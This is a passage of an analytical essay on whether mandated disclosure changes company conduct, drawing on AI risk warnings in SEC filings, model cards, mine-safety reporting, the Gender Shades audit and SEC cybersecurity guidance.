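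A larger weakness of the sample is that three quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that reports to the SEC. OpenAI, which is private, had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The databases also rely on news coverage, so they contain more incidents at large, English-speaking companies.

### More warnings since ChatGPT

The share of incidents that were of types companies had not already disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The number of these incidents stayed at about 25 to 35 a quarter, and their share fell because companies had more incidents of types they had already disclosed.

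Most companies added their warnings at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and rarely in response to their own failures. Only 6% of companies' first disclosures of a type of risk came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rise in more than 30,000 annual reports. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks grew from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business.

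The researchers then read the AI passages of 50 companies closely. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, and much of the wording was generic or hypothetical. Large technology companies tended to blame harms to society on misuse by others. None of the 50 disclosed anything about AI's environmental harm, the displacement of workers or the pollution of public information.

The sample of fifty companies is small, but the finding about public information matches that of the larger study. The two studies differ on jobs, perhaps because Allmendinger and colleagues counted passing mentions. They treated a 2018 Microsoft filing as disclosing harm to employment because the word "employment" appeared in a list of social issues.

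### Model cards and recorded harms

Model cards have a different blind spot. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risk, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the template's default text in place. The researchers compared the risks that developers did name with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database:

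| Category | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded harms |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limits of the system | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Developers concentrated on faults they could find by testing a model, and wrote little about how people might misuse it. When they did mention misuse, their descriptions were sometimes too vague to help. One developer of a video model listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk, leaving readers to infer that criminals could use such faces in scams, such as the deepfake videos that cost immigrants in Canada thousands of dollars.

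This comparison is weaker than the one with investors' reports because it does not match any model with its own incidents. Many of the incidents involved systems that were never on Hugging Face, such as a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray. The shares in each column also add up to 100%, so heavy attention to bias makes the other risks look neglected. The gap for malicious use is still too large to dismiss, and it matters because a developer can anticipate fraud without running a test.

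Researchers could study these questions much better if companies published how often harms occur after release. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) draws on more than 150 documents to review what 13 organisations publish about this. The public knows more than before about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

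Companies report sexual abuse images of children, but the frequency of most other misuse remains unknown. Figures such as OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment among ChatGPT users are rare. Partnership on AI judged that the leading organisations had made "moderate" progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest "limited" progress. The incident reports that California and the EU require will not soon give the public these figures, because companies send them to officials.

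The Foundation Model Transparency Index also cannot show whether disclosures name the harms that later occur, because changes in its average score reflect only how much companies publish.

### Mine safety after 2010

The best evidence that disclosure can change conduct comes from American mines. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 workers. Congress responded by requiring listed companies that own mines to include their safety records in their financial reports, and to file a notice within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger.

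*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) examines a law that required some mine owners to include safety records in their financial reports. The government had been publishing the same records online since 2000, so the study could test the effect of repeating public information where investors would see it. It compared mines whose owners had to report the records with mines whose owners did not, before and after the law.

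The researchers found that the law reduced citations for safety violations by 11%. They used the second group of mines to estimate what would probably have happened without the law. To illustrate with invented numbers, if citations fell from 100 to 80 at the first group and from 100 to 90 at the second, the law's effect would be the difference between 90 and 80, a fall of 11%. Injuries fell by 13%, but the safety improvements came with a fall of about 0.9% in labour productivity.

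This study isolates the effect of disclosure fairly well. The two groups of mines had followed similar trends for a decade before the law. They also reacted similarly to a 2006 safety law that followed earlier disasters and applied to every mine, so public anger alone is less likely to explain the difference. Mine owners report injuries themselves and might have hidden some, but citations, which government inspectors write, also fell.

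The results apply to displaying known facts more prominently. They do not show what would happen if a company published its safety record for the first time.

Investors are the likely reason for the change. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* quotes the researchers' description of imminent-danger filings as "the billboards of the financial community". When a company made such a filing, its share price fell by 0.41% on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment.

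### Face analysis after a public audit

In 2017 the Gender Shades audit tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It found that the software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers warned the companies privately in December 2017 and published the results, naming the companies, in February 2018.

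Researchers repeated the test that August and added two companies that the audit had not covered. This table gives the gap between the error rates for the worst-served and best-served groups, in percentage points:

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

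All three audited companies released new versions within seven months. The researchers had not given them the test photographs, but the published audit contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the set. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to this test.

The case isolates the effect of disclosure less well than the mine study does. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse starting point. The audited companies might also have fixed the problem without publicity. The changes were fast and large enough that the audit probably had some effect, but nobody can say how much.

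The improvement was also narrow. In a later US government test of 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

It may have been essential that outsiders produced these figures. IBM ran its own version of the test on its new software and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the researchers measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident.

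### Cybersecurity warnings after 2011

A rule can also change what companies write without making it more useful. In October 2011 the SEC issued guidance on disclosing cybersecurity risks. *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors* (Li, No and Wang, 2018) found that before the guidance, a cybersecurity warning in a company's annual report was linked to later incidents at that company. Afterwards the link was no longer statistically significant. Li, No and Wang suggest that the guidance may have encouraged companies to include a warning whatever their level of risk.

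An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 20 of 100 companies will suffer a breach:

| | Companies that warn | Share of them breached | Companies that stay silent | Share of them breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the guidance | 30 | 40% | 70 | 11% |
| After the guidance | 95 | 20% | 5 | 20% |

Since the guidance, nearly every company gives a warning, so investors can no longer use warnings to pick out the riskier companies, even if every warning is true.

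The study does not isolate the effect of the guidance, because the guidance applied to all listed companies at once and hackers may have started to attack a wider range of companies after 2011. The study also did not measure whether companies improved their security. But AI warnings have spread in much the same way since 2022, so coverage could rise while reports become less informative. Li and colleagues also found a link between the length of the warnings and later incidents, which suggests that the details of a warning can remain useful even when its presence is not.

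### The general case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider think most compulsory disclosure is a mistake. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they surveyed research on loans, medical consent, contracts and other fields, and concluded that disclosure regularly fails to improve people's decisions.

They argue that too many things have to go right for disclosure to work. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must collect it and present it clearly, and readers must notice it, understand it and use it well. If there were eight such steps and each independently succeeded 80% of the time, all eight would succeed only about 17% of the time.

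Better writing solves only part of the problem. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), an essay by the same professors, gives the example of American mortgages. A government agency designed a clear new form that did well in experiments, but it is one of at least 50 forms that borrowers receive. The tutoring company's customers would have the same problem if every app their children used came with its own risk statement.

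Ben-Shahar and Schneider also describe harms that disclosure causes. It helps educated readers most, burdens small companies more than large ones, and gives lawmakers an excuse to avoid stronger rules. They cite research that found that publishing hospitals' results left sicker patients worse off. Hospitals can improve their figures by turning these patients away.

Their survey is good evidence against relying on parents to protect students by reading system cards, but much weaker evidence against disclosure in general. Their argument is about standard information meant to help one person choose, whereas the mine law worked through investors and managers. The survey also combines studies of very different quality, so it does not isolate the effect of disclosure the way the mine study does.

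A critic replied in The Regulatory Review that the professors ignore apparent successes, such as energy labels and greenhouse gas reporting, and that having to publish can lead a company to examine itself. The critic gives mostly examples and no measured effects, so the reply shows that the professors' claim is too broad but not how often disclosure works.

The professors believe that expert intermediaries, who digest complex information for others, do not need disclosure laws. This is the hardest part of their argument to apply to AI. A reviewer can test a public chatbot without such a law, but cannot count the failures in a company's private logs. Mutual funds also relied on facts about mines that the government had forced owners to reveal.

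### What the successful cases share

The mine law and the face-analysis audit had three things in common that most AI disclosures lack:

| Case | Measured quantity | Attentive reader | Cost of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety records | Citations and injuries | Investors | Lower share price, lost investment |
| Face-analysis audit | Error rates by sex and skin type | Journalists, customers and rivals | Embarrassment beside named competitors |
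| Mortgage forms | Interest rates and fees | Few borrowers | Little, if nobody compares |
| AI risks in annual reports | Usually none | Investors | Little, if every company gives the same warning |

Disclosing a measured quantity lets readers see whether a company has improved. But it has little effect unless readers notice the result, as the mortgage forms show, and have some way to penalize the company for a bad one.

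Two successes do not prove that the combination of figures, readers and a reason to care always works. Hospitals had all three, and some of their patients suffered as a result.

The invented developer could still learn from the mines by publishing the number of dependent students per 1,000, as measured by an outside researcher, instead of writing that companionship can be habit-forming. A group of school districts could compare that figure with those of rival assistants before renewing its contracts. The districts should also ask how many students each company had excluded from its product or its study, because a developer could lower its rate by excluding the loneliest students.
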